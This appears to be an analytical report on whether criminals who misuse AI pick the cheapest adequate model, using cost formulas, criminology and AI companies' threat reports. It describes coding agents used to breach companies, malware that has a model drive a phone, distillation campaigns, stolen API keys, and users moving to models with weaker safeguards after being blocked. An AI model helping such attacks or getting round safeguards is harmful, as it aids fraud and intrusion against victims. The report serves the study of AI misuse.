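# Do criminals use the cheapest AI model that will do the job?

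## What does the claim say, and why might it be true?

Fraudsters use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to draft messages to their victims. Hackers use them to write and debug code, and propagandists and spies use them to translate and look things up. These users can choose among hundreds of models, which differ in capability, price and how much misuse they allow. One hypothesis is that misuse concentrates on the *cheapest adequate model*, meaning the model with the lowest total cost to the user among those that can do a given task well enough. If so, criminals seldom use the most capable models, because few crimes need them.

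Two cases from 2026 suggest different answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends a description of the victim's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small and cheap models, and carries out the taps and swipes the model returns. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a near-novice who broke into those companies with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both are coding agents, meaning models set up to carry out tasks over many steps by using tools, with little human direction. Which case is more typical of misuse matters for where AI companies should put their safety effort, and for laws that single out models by the amount of computation used to train them.

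### Tiers, prices and the date of use

Companies charge for most models by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word, with a higher rate for what the model writes than for what the user sends. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for Anthropic's most capable generally available model, lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fable 5.2 is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at the date of use, and the page compares it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2, if one works back from the discounts on stored text. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. It is a small hosted model, meaning a cheaper, less capable model that a company runs on its own servers and sells access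 to. The same number of tokens costs eight times as much on Fable 5.2 as on Haiku 4.5.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, such as one from Alibaba's Qwen family, without the developer's oversight. These models range from ones small enough to run on a phone to ones that need a rack of servers. Users pay for hardware or a hosting service, and the developer cannot ban them. Some people alter open-weight models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, and these altered versions are called uncensored models.

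A model's tier is its place in the range from small to frontier, by capability and price, on the day somebody used it. The date matters because the range moves quickly. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists those models at $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, which Mythos 5 replaced. Fable 5.2 is cheaper still, and Opus 5.5 now outscores Fable 5.1 on nearly every test in Anthropic's comparison, at two fifths of the input price. A hacker who used Fable 5.1 when it was Anthropic's best model was using a frontier model. Judging old cases by today's range would bias any count towards the claim, since every model looks weak and cheap in hindsight.

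Whether a cheaper model is good enough depends on the task. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, Opus 5.5 scores 87.2%, close to the 89.3% scored by the more expensive Fable 5.2. On the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, Opus 5.5 scores only 21.3%, compared with 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on one measure of office work. Anthropic recommends choosing the cheapest adequate model to its legitimate customers too, advising them to start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work.

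Total cost is everything a model costs its user, including the price, labour, failed attempts, refusals, bans and the risk of exposure. Safeguards can raise it far above the list price for a criminal, though not for an honest user such as a novelist. Safeguards are the measures companies take against misuse, such as trained refusals, automated filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans. For example, when Anthropic's filters flag a cybersecurity question to Fable 5.2 in most of the company's applications, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a hacker who picked the strongest model may not get its help. Anthropic also keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and offers the fuller cyber capabilities to security teams that apply for them.

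### Three meanings of "concentrate"

If misuse is concentrated on one kind of model, that could mean most malicious *users* choose it, most malicious *activity* runs on it, or most of the *harm* comes from it. Each can be true of a different kind of model. Suppose 950 criminals use cheap models and do $1,000 of damage each, while 50 use frontier models and do $100,000 each. Then 95% of the users are on cheap models, but 84% of the damage comes from frontier models.

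The opening cases show how much the result can depend on whether we count users, activity or harm. The attacker in the Help Net Security case is one user. But the OALABS (Open Analysis) researchers who recovered the files report in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* that they collected over 1,000 agent sessions, so by volume of activity this person counts as much as a small crowd of casual users. It is uncertain how much the person counts by harm. The breaches of at least 14 companies are harmful in themselves, but Help Net Security notes that nothing in the logs confirmed that the attacker made money from the stolen data.

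The same ambiguity arises with PROMPTSPY, which uses a cheap model. One developer chose the model once, and after that every infected phone can send requests to it all day. Counting developers would give one, counting requests might give millions, and counting victims might give very few, since Google found no apps containing the program in its app store.

The claim matters most for policy when it is about harm, which is also the hardest to measure. A single mass-casualty attack carried out with a frontier model's help could do more harm than years of petty fraud committed with small models, and counting accounts or requests would not reveal that risk. The claim is most plausible for users and less plausible for activity, and it needs separate evidence for harm.

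### Three rival hypotheses

Criminals might instead use the most capable model they can get, because it would work better and AI is cheap next to the proceeds of crime. They might use the model they know best, which they already have open for other purposes. Or they might use the least guarded model, because refusals and bans are bigger obstacles for them than price or ability. These hypotheses predict different choices for easy and hard tasks, and different reasons for switching models.

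| Users choose the model that is... | For an easy task | For a hard task | They switch when... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest and adequate | A small or free model | Whatever can do it, at times a frontier model | A cheaper model becomes good enough |
| Most capable | A frontier model | A frontier model | A better model comes out |
| Most familiar | The product they already use | The product they already use | The people around them switch |
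| Least guarded | An uncensored model or a lax host | An uncensored model or a lax host | Safeguards tighten |

Much of the everyday evidence fits several rows at once. A fraudster who writes emails with the free version of ChatGPT is using something cheap, adequate and familiar. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that research and troubleshooting are the most common malicious use of language models, as well as the most common ordinary use. We would expect this if small models are enough for most criminals, and equally if criminals use what everybody uses.

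The least-guarded hypothesis is easier to challenge. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that hackers of all skill levels work with "mostly closed AI models", meaning models whose parameters stay with the developer. If avoiding refusals and bans mattered most to these hackers, they should have been using open-weight models. But the finding rests on prompt logs that Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* gathered from machines running applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so it could easily miss attackers who ran an open-weight model with other software. The application's name also isn't enough to identify the model's tier, since Claude Code, for example, can run on several of Anthropic's models.

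*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of criminal forums, gives some support to two of the rivals. It drew on an archive of more than 100 million posts and chat messages and found that forum users mostly adopted mainstream, legitimate products rather than tools built for crime, which favours familiarity. It also found encouraging signs that safeguards hold misuse back, which suggests that refusals are a real obstacle for users. The study adds an option missing from the table, which is to use no model. Low-skilled offenders got little from AI coding assistants compared with the ready-made scripts that already circulate, so for them the cheapest adequate tool was a script.

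The claim can become untestable if it refers to total cost, because every rival explanation can be recast as a kind of cost. A familiar product saves labour, an unguarded one avoids refusals, and a strong one avoids failed attempts, so a defender could describe any choice as the cheapest adequate one. To be testable, the claim needs costs that an outsider can estimate without first looking at what the criminal chose. Evidence against it would then include hackers who pay frontier prices for phishing emails that a small model writes equally well, or who persist with an uncensored model's broken code when a mainstream model would have written working code at a lower total cost, even counting bans.

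### What a success costs

A simple formula turns the definitions into predictions:

*cost per success = (price + labour + expected loss from refusals and bans) ÷ probability of success*

The sum in brackets is the cost of one attempt. Price is the model's fee, and labour is the value of the time the user spends giving instructions and checking the result. The expected loss is the chance of a refusal or ban times the cost of recovering from one. For example, if a fresh account costs $20 and one attempt in fifty ends in a ban, bans add an average of 40 cents to the cost of each attempt. Dividing by the probability of success accounts for failures, since a user who succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that the user can tell success from failure, and that a failure costs nothing beyond the attempt. A botched break-in that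 alerts the victim violates the last assumption, and the formula then understates the value of reliability.

The first example is a short task, such as writing a persuasive email, and all the numbers that follow are illustrative. A weak model costs $0.05 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while a strong model costs $0.50 and succeeds 99% of the time. If there are no other costs, a success costs $0.05 ÷ 0.90, or about $0.06, with the weak model and $0.50 ÷ 0.99, or about $0.51, with the strong one. The weak model is about nine times cheaper per success, and at these prices it would remain cheaper until its success rate fell below about 10%.

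Counting the user's labour can change which model is cheaper. If each attempt also takes $4.45 worth of the user's time, a success costs $5.00 on either model. Above $4.45, the strong model is cheaper even for this easy task, because the weak model's extra failures waste time worth more than the savings on tokens. A skilled hacker who values an hour at $100 reaches that point if each attempt takes just under three minutes. So the claim should hold best where the user's time is worth little or where nobody checks the output, as in a program like PROMPTSPY that calls the model by itself.

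An agent working its way through a company's network might have to complete fifty steps, with one failed step ruining the whole run. If the weak model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes 8% of its runs (0.95 to the power of 50). At 99% per step, the strong model completes 61%. If a run costs $5 on the weak model and $25 on the strong one, a success costs about $65 on the weak model and $41 on the strong one.

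| Illustrative task | Model | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Weak | $0.05 | 90% | $0.06 |
| Short | Strong | $0.50 | 99% | $0.51 |
| Fifty steps | Weak | $5 | 8% | $65 |
| Fifty steps | Strong | $25 | 61% | $41 |

With these reliabilities, and a strong model that costs five times as much, the two break even at about 39 steps. This result is sensitive to the weak model's reliability. If that rises from 95% to 96% per step, the weak model's cost per success falls to about $38.50, which makes it the cheaper choice again. The result depends even more on the assumption that one failed step ruins the run. If the agent can notice a failed step and repeat it, the fifty steps cost about $5.26 on the weak model and $25.25 on the strong one. Frontier models are therefore the cheaper choice for long tasks only where errors are hard to notice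 or undo. That is often true of break-ins, because defenders react to mistakes, but not of bulk translation.

Both opening cases can fit the same rule. Reading a phone's screen and choosing where to tap is a short task, repeated many times without human involvement. Breaching a company takes many steps, and an unskilled attacker cannot do the ones the model fails at. The cheapest adequate model can be a frontier model, so the claim that criminals *seldom* use frontier models also depends on whether most of what they want done is short, easy or possible to do with some mistakes.

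### When someone else pays

Stolen access is the use of a hosted model through another customer's keys or account, at that customer's expense. The criminal pays nothing for the model, so the cost per success is just labour and risk, divided by the probability of success. If labour and risk are equal for the two models, the more reliable one always costs less per success. In the fifty-step task, with $5 of labour per attempt, a success costs $65 on the weak model and about $8 on the strong one. The strong model becomes cheaper even on the short task, where, with $1 of labour per attempt, a success costs $1.11 on the weak model and $1.01 on the strong one.

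A criminal may have to buy a stolen key, but it costs the same whichever model they then use, and it usually gives access to every tier the victim can use. Expensive models still have a drawback, because they run up the victim's bill faster, and a victim who notices the bill will cancel the key. Flat-rate subscriptions also weaken the reason to choose a cheaper model, though less strongly, for people who do pay. Anthropic's ordinary paid plans include Fable 5.2, and subscribers pay nothing extra to ask the best model another question until they reach a usage limit.

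Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys, the credentials that give software access to a model, to sustain a campaign against multiple victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers now seek anonymous "premium tier access" and subsidise their operations by abusing free trials and cycling through accounts. The demand for premium access partly supports the hypothesis that criminals use the most capable model. But people who did not care about price would not go to such lengths to avoid paying it. The evidence fits a user who weighs cost against capability and has found a way to lower the cost.

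### Why expect offenders to count costs?

The formula is a special case of a much older approach to crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published as an article in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. In his account, offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain or lose, and need not differ in basic motivation. The number of offences someone commits then depends on the probability of conviction, the punishment, and what other legal and illegal work would pay. Becker also repeats a generalisation common among people with judicial experience, that a change in the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than a change in the punishment does, and adds that none of the prominent theories helps explain why. If this generalisation holds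 for AI, frequent, mild penalties such as account bans should affect criminals' choice of model more than the small chance that a company's logs will lead to an arrest.

Becker's offender weighs one offence at a time, but most online crime is done in bulk, which makes it harder to profit from. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) set out to explain why fewer than 5% of internet users have an account hijacked each year, even though most ignore most security advice and about 20% use a pet's name or a significant date as a password. They argue that an attack has to pay on average over everyone the attacker tries, including those on whom it fails. A dog's name might open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts are worth.

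Their expression for the attacker's expected gain uses the same quantities as the formula above. It multiplies the probability that each target succumbs by the gain from that target and adds up the results. It then reduces the total to account for the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud, and subtracts the cost of the attack. Each attacker picks the attack with the largest expected gain. Because attackers have different costs, the best attack for one may be a poor one for another, which is why many methods of stealing passwords coexist. The same should be true of models. A teenager with unlimited time, a fraud ring with paid staff and a thief with someone else's API key can each choose the cheapest adequate model and end up with different ones.

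Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, divides attacks by how their cost grows. Doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost of a scalable attack, such as mass phishing, while the cost of a non-scalable attack rises in proportion to the number of targets because each needs individual effort. Florêncio and Herley suppose that a spammer might reach 350 million people for $100. If a model wrote each of them a personal message of 200 tokens, the output alone would cost $350,000 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.8 million on Claude Fable 5.2, at list prices. The best estimate that Herley cites for the revenue of all the world's spammers is tens of millions of dollars a year. For mass mailing, even a small hosted model is therefore too expensive to use on every message, and it makes more sense for a spammer to have the model write one good template.

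Price should govern the choice of model in bulk crime but matter little in attacks on chosen victims. Herley argues in an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, that someone who puts effort into each victim reaches far fewer people and has to make up for it by finding much more valuable victims. When the potential gain is large, $25 for a run on a strong model is negligible. Other expenses are also much larger than the model's fee. Herley points out that stealing bank passwords is the easy part of bank fraud, and that the limiting factor is recruiting money mules, people who pass on the proceeds before the bank can reverse the transfer. When the limiting factor is outside the computer, a cheaper model saves almost nothing and a better one earns little more.

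Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attackers who know their victim, attackers who act out of revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame, and the patient, well-funded groups that security firms call advanced persistent threats. State spies and terrorists also fall outside the model. They still face constraints, but money is probably not the main one. A spy agency, for example, may care more about keeping its queries out of an American company's logs than about price.

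Offenders may not calculate which option is best at all, and the economist Herbert Simon doubted that anyone does. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he observed that a perfectly rational chooser has to know every option, attach a value to every outcome and rank them all, and that there is no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complex. Simon proposed that people instead set an aspiration level and search until something meets it, which he called satisficing. In his example, a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price takes the first offer that reaches it, without waiting to learn what the best offer would have been.

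Satisficing supports the idea that criminals settle for an adequate model, but undermines the idea that they look for the cheapest one. A satisficer stops searching at the first model that will do, so has no reason to look for a better or cheaper one. Most people first try the model they already know. Simon's account thus predicts something close to the familiarity hypothesis, with criminals switching only after a failure, a ban or a large bill. When the familiar model is also free, as with the basic versions of the big chatbots, Simon's account and the cheapest-model claim predict the same choice.

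Simon also argued in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), that data on whole markets cannot distinguish people who maximise from people who satisfice. People buy less of a thing when its price rises, but Becker himself had shown that many decision rules, including irrational ones, produce the same pattern, because a budget buys less at a higher price. The same problem applies to tokens. A budget of $40 buys one million output tokens from Fable 5.2 or eight million from Haiku 4.5. If criminals chose between the two by tossing a coin, and then spent equal sums, they would still produce eight times as much text on the cheaper model. A large volume of misuse on cheap models is therefore weak evidence that anyone chose them because they were adequate. Stronger evidence would come from individual decisions in which someone with access to both models chose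 one for a particular task.

Such decisions become visible when something blocks an offender's usual method. Criminologists study what happens next as displacement. In the case of AI, displacement means that blocked users move to another model or method, which offsets some of the benefit of blocking them. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, argued that displacement depends on "choice-structuring properties", the particular mix of opportunities, costs and benefits of each kind of crime. In their view, an offender who loses one option readily moves to another with a similar mix and may give up if there is none. *Displacement*, Hesseling's review of the empirical studies, likewise reports that offenders are most likely to switch when the alternative is familiar or has the same properties as the crime they had to abandon.

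For AI, this suggests that a fraudster banned from one chatbot is much more likely to try another chatbot than to rent a server and install an open-weight model, even if the open-weight model would be cheaper per message. Running his own model would require different skills, payment arrangements and daily routines, and the labour of learning them is part of the total cost. A seller who offers an open-weight model through an ordinary chat window removes most of that labour, and so most of the obstacle to switching. It is hard to say how often blocked users move to another tool at all. Hesseling cites several researchers who suspect that the extent of displacement may be impossible to establish, because offenders can change target, method, place and time at once. An AI company that bans an account usually cannot see what its owner uses next.

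## What do AI companies' own reports show about which models are misused?

An AI company knows which of its models answered each request, because it charges different prices for different models. Its records could therefore show better than any outside source how misuse is divided between its cheaper and more expensive models. Several AI companies publish threat-intelligence reports, which describe malicious activity they have observed. The most relevant finding comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that almost none of its recent cases involved its strongest models. This is only weak evidence that criminals seldom use frontier models, because the result depends on which models the people in those cases could have used.

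### How a company finds misuse

Anthropic finds malicious users through classifiers (automated filters that flag suspicious requests), its threat-intelligence team, and tips from outsiders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) credits one lead to a group that tracks the Wagner mercenary network and another to OpenAI. Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same people, ban the accounts, and share identifying details with governments and other companies. Some users are easy to identify. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scam workers in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

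A company can usually read the prompts, uploaded files and code that pass through its own models, so it may see a propaganda campaign while its operators are still planning it. But Anthropic writes that it loses sight of influence operations once they go live, and then relies on public sources and other companies. Anthropic also cannot see what a model does on an offender's own computer, and some of its business customers have agreements under which it keeps no record of their conversations. One platform it investigated used such an agreement to hide what its users were asking.

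Many individual requests are also ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or malicious depending on the context. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across many requests. These patterns are harder to find when a user makes few requests or spreads them over several accounts.

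An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, while a single account that Anthropic investigated was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A tally of banned accounts would count the propagandist 29 times and all the reseller's customers as one user.

Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. A fraudster who used a small model to correct the spelling in an email probably wouldn't appear, even if thousands did the same. The published cases can show what some offenders did with a model, but we can't use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

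### The missing Fable and Mythos cases

Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its roughly forty cases involve hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The users worked with Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, which involved distillation, included the use of Fable or a Mythos-class model.

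Haiku, Sonnet and Opus cover almost the whole range of tiers, from Anthropic's small hosted model to the strongest Claude available to the general public before Fable. The newest Opus was a frontier model at the start of 2026, so the cases could include frontier models even though Fable is absent. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases involved each of the three tiers. It names particular versions only in two of the five biological cases and some of the distillation cases, and says only that the hackers, propagandists, spies and fraudsters used Claude.

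Release dates probably explain much of the absence. Anthropic launched Fable 5 sometime in 2026, so nobody could have used it in the first weeks of the period, and it may have launched much later. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, which Anthropic published on June 3, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) described Mythos Preview as a sign of where hacking capabilities were heading, contrasted it with the "generally available models" that attackers were using, and did not mention Fable. Several of the September cases date from the spring, including a hacktivist's attacks on European political parties, a network of fake dating apps that was running in April, and most of the biological cases, in which Anthropic uncovered the activity or banned the accounts in May.

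How informative Fable's absence is depends on how many of the report's cases were active after its launch. Leaving out distillation, the report has about 36 cases. Suppose one in ten offenders of the kind Anthropic writes about would have used Fable once it was on sale. If all 36 had been active after the launch, the chance of finding no Fable user among them would be about 2% (0.9 to the power of 36), so the absence would be informative. If only twelve had been, the chance would be 28%, and the absence would be only weak evidence. These figures are a rough guide, because Anthropic did not draw its cases at random. Its selection also makes the absence more informative in one way, since the first serious crime committed with Fable would have been novel and Anthropic would have had a reason to include it.

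Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, but it does not offer either model to the general public, and that restriction is enough to explain the absence. At least one criminal group wanted a better model than the public ones. This Russian-speaking group, which had previously extorted hotel-booking and financial companies, began attacking AI companies with the stated goal of getting access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. A tally of the models the group used would therefore include only weaker ones, despite its efforts to get a stronger one.

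The best direct evidence is that safeguards influence which model people choose, though it comes from very few cases. Zhipu, the Chinese lab that makes the GLM models, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities by distillation. Anthropic reports that its safeguards degraded the attempt until Zhipu gave up, and that Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. This is displacement, but not to a cheap model. Zhipu took the answers it wanted from the other company's best model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

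In one of the biological cases, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu worked for weeks with Claude Sonnet 4, then moved to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 4. Anthropic says its filters blocked this kind of work on stronger models, which confined the researcher to its weakest ones. From usage data alone, the researcher would seem to have chosen a cheap model that was good enough. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical, so the models may not even have been adequate for what the researcher wanted. In another case, the filters did not block the request, and a reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour.

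Anthropic has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, and outsiders cannot check its explanation of why these users moved. But both accounts are specific, and in the Zhipu case Anthropic effectively admits, against its own interest, that a customer found Opus 4.6 less well protected.

Price has much less support as an explanation. Fable 5 cost ten times as much as Haiku 4.5 at launch, so some users may well have avoided it for that reason. But Anthropic does not describe anyone who turned down a stronger Claude model because of its price. Some of the most serious offenders weren't paying at all, so price gave them no reason to avoid Fable 5 if it was available to them. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used their victims' API keys to run attacks, and the hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month.

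People may also have misused Fable without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic watches Fable more closely than its older models, which makes this less likely for the activities its filters cover. But investigations take time, and misuse of the newest model is the most likely to still be under investigation when a report is published. Rerouting could also hide some attempts. If Fable 5 already passed flagged cybersecurity questions to an older Opus model, as Fable 5.2 does, Anthropic could have recorded a hacker who chose Fable as a user of Opus.

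The timing of the launch and the restrictions on Mythos could together explain most of the absence, even if offenders have no preference for cheap models. Safeguards explain the one documented attempt on Fable. The finding is compatible with the claim that criminals use the cheapest model that will do the job, but it would look much the same if every offender had wanted the best model available.

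### Distillation and the volume of misuse

The distillation cases are much larger than the other operations. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba between May and July 2026, and at its peak Alibaba sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Adding the totals for Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi, which cover different periods, gives about 190 million exchanges. For comparison, the fake dating apps, one of the busiest of the other operations, sent 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks.

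The laboratories aimed these campaigns at Opus-class models. If we count distillation as misuse and measure misuse by volume of activity, the largest body of misuse that Anthropic has documented therefore ran mostly on the top tier then open to the public, or close to it. This is consistent with the claim that criminals use the cheapest model that will do the job, because a laboratory needs a strong model to copy a strong model's abilities. But "most misuse of Claude runs on small models" could be true of fraudsters and hackers and still be false of misuse overall.

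Whether distillation belongs in the total is debatable. The companies involved used fake identities and stolen credentials, which are common criminal methods, but their aim was to build a competing product. Most people who ask which models criminals use are thinking of fraud and hacking, so they have reason to check whether a percentage includes distillation before relying on it.

### A year of banned accounts

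Guru and colleagues come closer to a systematic count. They studied 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these accounts because Anthropic had enough detail about each to map its activity onto MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques. They recorded 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques.

Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 560 of the 832, or 67%, used Claude to develop malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered. The median user used 16 techniques.

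The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the threat the user poses, including intent and technical skill, up to 35 reflect how much the model and its interface could enable the requested harm, and up to 30 reflect the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users who asked for help with lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

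Technical sophistication was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28). In a shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic adds that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company takes this as a sign that AI can now do technical work for people who could not do it themselves. Such people depend on the model to get things right, so by the earlier arithmetic a reliable model should be worth more to them.

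Guru and colleagues break down the accounts by interface, not by model, and report that 80% misused Claude Code. People who used only the chat window, only the API or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. Knowing the interface is not enough to tell which tier of model someone used. The share of all banned hackers who misused Claude Code may also be lower than 80%, because a coding agent leaves a long trail of commands and files, which probably made its users more likely to meet the requirement for detailed evidence.

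The missing breakdown, which Anthropic presumably has the records to produce, would be a good test of the cheapest-model claim. If offenders weigh cost against reliability, the 54 users who attempted lateral movement, where mistakes are hard to undo, should have chosen stronger models than those who only wrote malware, which they could test and fix before using. If offenders use whatever Claude Code offers by default, both groups should have used similar models.

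Without them, the rise in risk scores is also hard to interpret. Users may have moved to stronger models during the year. Or they may have stayed on the same tier while Anthropic upgraded the models in it, so a hacker could have become more dangerous without changing tiers. Guru and colleagues mention a third possibility, that Anthropic became better at detecting serious misuse.

### Several models in one operation

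By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 malicious networks and noticed, among other trends, that offenders increasingly used more than one AI model. These cases help test whether criminals use the cheapest model that will do the job, because someone who uses two models for two jobs has chosen between them, and the reason is sometimes visible. Someone who uses only ChatGPT may never have considered another model.

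People often use a second model because the first cannot do part of the job at all. A Russian propaganda operation used ChatGPT to write scripts and then to write prompts for another company's video generator. Another Russia-linked user asked ChatGPT for prompts to give to Gemini, which appears to have produced a banner image for a fake Kenyan news page. The Bangladeshi propagandist had Claude write 1,500 image prompts, which Anthropic thinks probably went to other companies' models because Claude does not generate images. These people needed pictures or videos, so we can infer little from their choices about the role of price or general capability.

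In other cases the reason was a refusal. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Anthropic describes a platform for life scientists whose developer added a fallback to a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse, but kept Claude for everything else. This fits the least-guarded hypothesis only for the blocked requests, since a user who cared only about avoiding refusals would have moved everything to the permissive model.

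Some operators wanted a model that nobody could cut off. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, but the platform runs on models on the service's own machines. Anthropic's ban on the account stopped the development work, but the platform kept running. A Chinese military researcher likewise connected targeting software built with Claude to a model on an internal network.

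This division of labour complicates any count of which models are misused. The Malian platform may send far more requests to its local models than the consultant ever sent to Claude, so counting requests would attribute almost all the activity to the local models. Yet the consultant relied on Claude for the engineering that made those requests possible. A stronger model used briefly to build a tool can matter more than the cheaper one that runs it every day, and Anthropic can see only the stronger model's use.

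The studio behind the fake dating apps came closest to matching models to the difficulty of the task. It used Claude to run invented personas, which had to sustain whole conversations without human help. A small model from another company suggested short replies for paid workers to tap, scored the attractiveness of faces and moderated photos. A third model edited images. Giving the small model the simple, repetitive jobs makes economic sense, and it is what we would expect if criminals use the cheapest model that will do the job. However, Anthropic does not say why the studio chose this arrangement or which Claude model ran the personas.

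The second omission matters a good deal. If each of the 2.36 million messages needed 1,000 tokens of input and 50 of output, two weeks of conversation would cost about $3,000 at Haiku 4.5's list price and about $24,000 at Fable 5.2's. The studio bought its access through resellers and may have paid less. If it used Haiku, the case would be strong evidence for the claim, because a business with a large bill would have matched a cheap model to each job. If it used Opus, the studio would have been paying for quality in the part of the fraud that victims saw.

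Some users also turn up at more than one company doing much the same thing. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation that used Claude, OpenAI linked it to people OpenAI had banned the year before. A tip from OpenAI about returning offenders led Anthropic to a Kenyan marketer who was mass-producing political tweets. These cases are consistent with people switching to another company's model after a ban, but the same people might have been using both products all along.

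### What OpenAI's users needed, and what they used

In OpenAI's cases, many offenders seem to need very little from a model. In October 2025, OpenAI found that scammers mostly used ChatGPT for relatively simple tasks such as translation, and that offenders were adding AI to their existing methods. It found no evidence that its models had given the hackers in that report new offensive capabilities. A Chinese-speaking group mainly gained fluent phishing emails and quicker routine coding.

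In February 2026 OpenAI gave an example of how little the quality of the text may matter. A Russia-linked user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts on X. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. A bigger audience would probably have helped the unpopular tweet more than a better model.

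This supports half of the claim, because a small model would have been adequate for much of what these people were doing. It does not show that they used one. Someone may use a frontier model to translate a love letter to a fraud victim because that is the model the application provides. OpenAI does not name the ChatGPT model used in any of the cases in its October 2025, February 2026 or June 2026 reports.

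OpenAI names specific versions only of other developers' models. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, a system that recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. In October 2025, it also reported that a group using ChatGPT for phishing and malware had researched what it could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not tell whether the group went ahead.

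Not all Chinese operators use Chinese models, though. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts, some of them attacking American data centres. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so the operators had to use VPNs, and they could presumably have used a Chinese model to write short comments with less trouble. This seems to be evidence against the claim that criminals use the cheapest model that will do the job, at least if ChatGPT's English was no better for the purpose. OpenAI wrote that it was "not in a position to determine what drove this choice". The operators may have chosen ChatGPT because they were familiar with it, because it wrote better English, or because they wanted to use the same tools as their intended audience.

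Google reports more precisely in one case, identifying Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in its threat tracker as the model behind PROMPTSPY. It can do so because the malicious program itself uses the model. When people type requests into a chatbot or coding agent, outsiders depend on the company to disclose which model they used.

| Source | What it discloses about models | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
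| Anthropic, September 2026 | Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in use; no Fable or Mythos, except in one distillation case | The number of cases on each tier, and the versions used for hacking, propaganda, surveillance, weapons and fraud |
| Guru and colleagues, June 2026 | Interfaces only: 80% of accounts misused Claude Code | Any breakdown by model |
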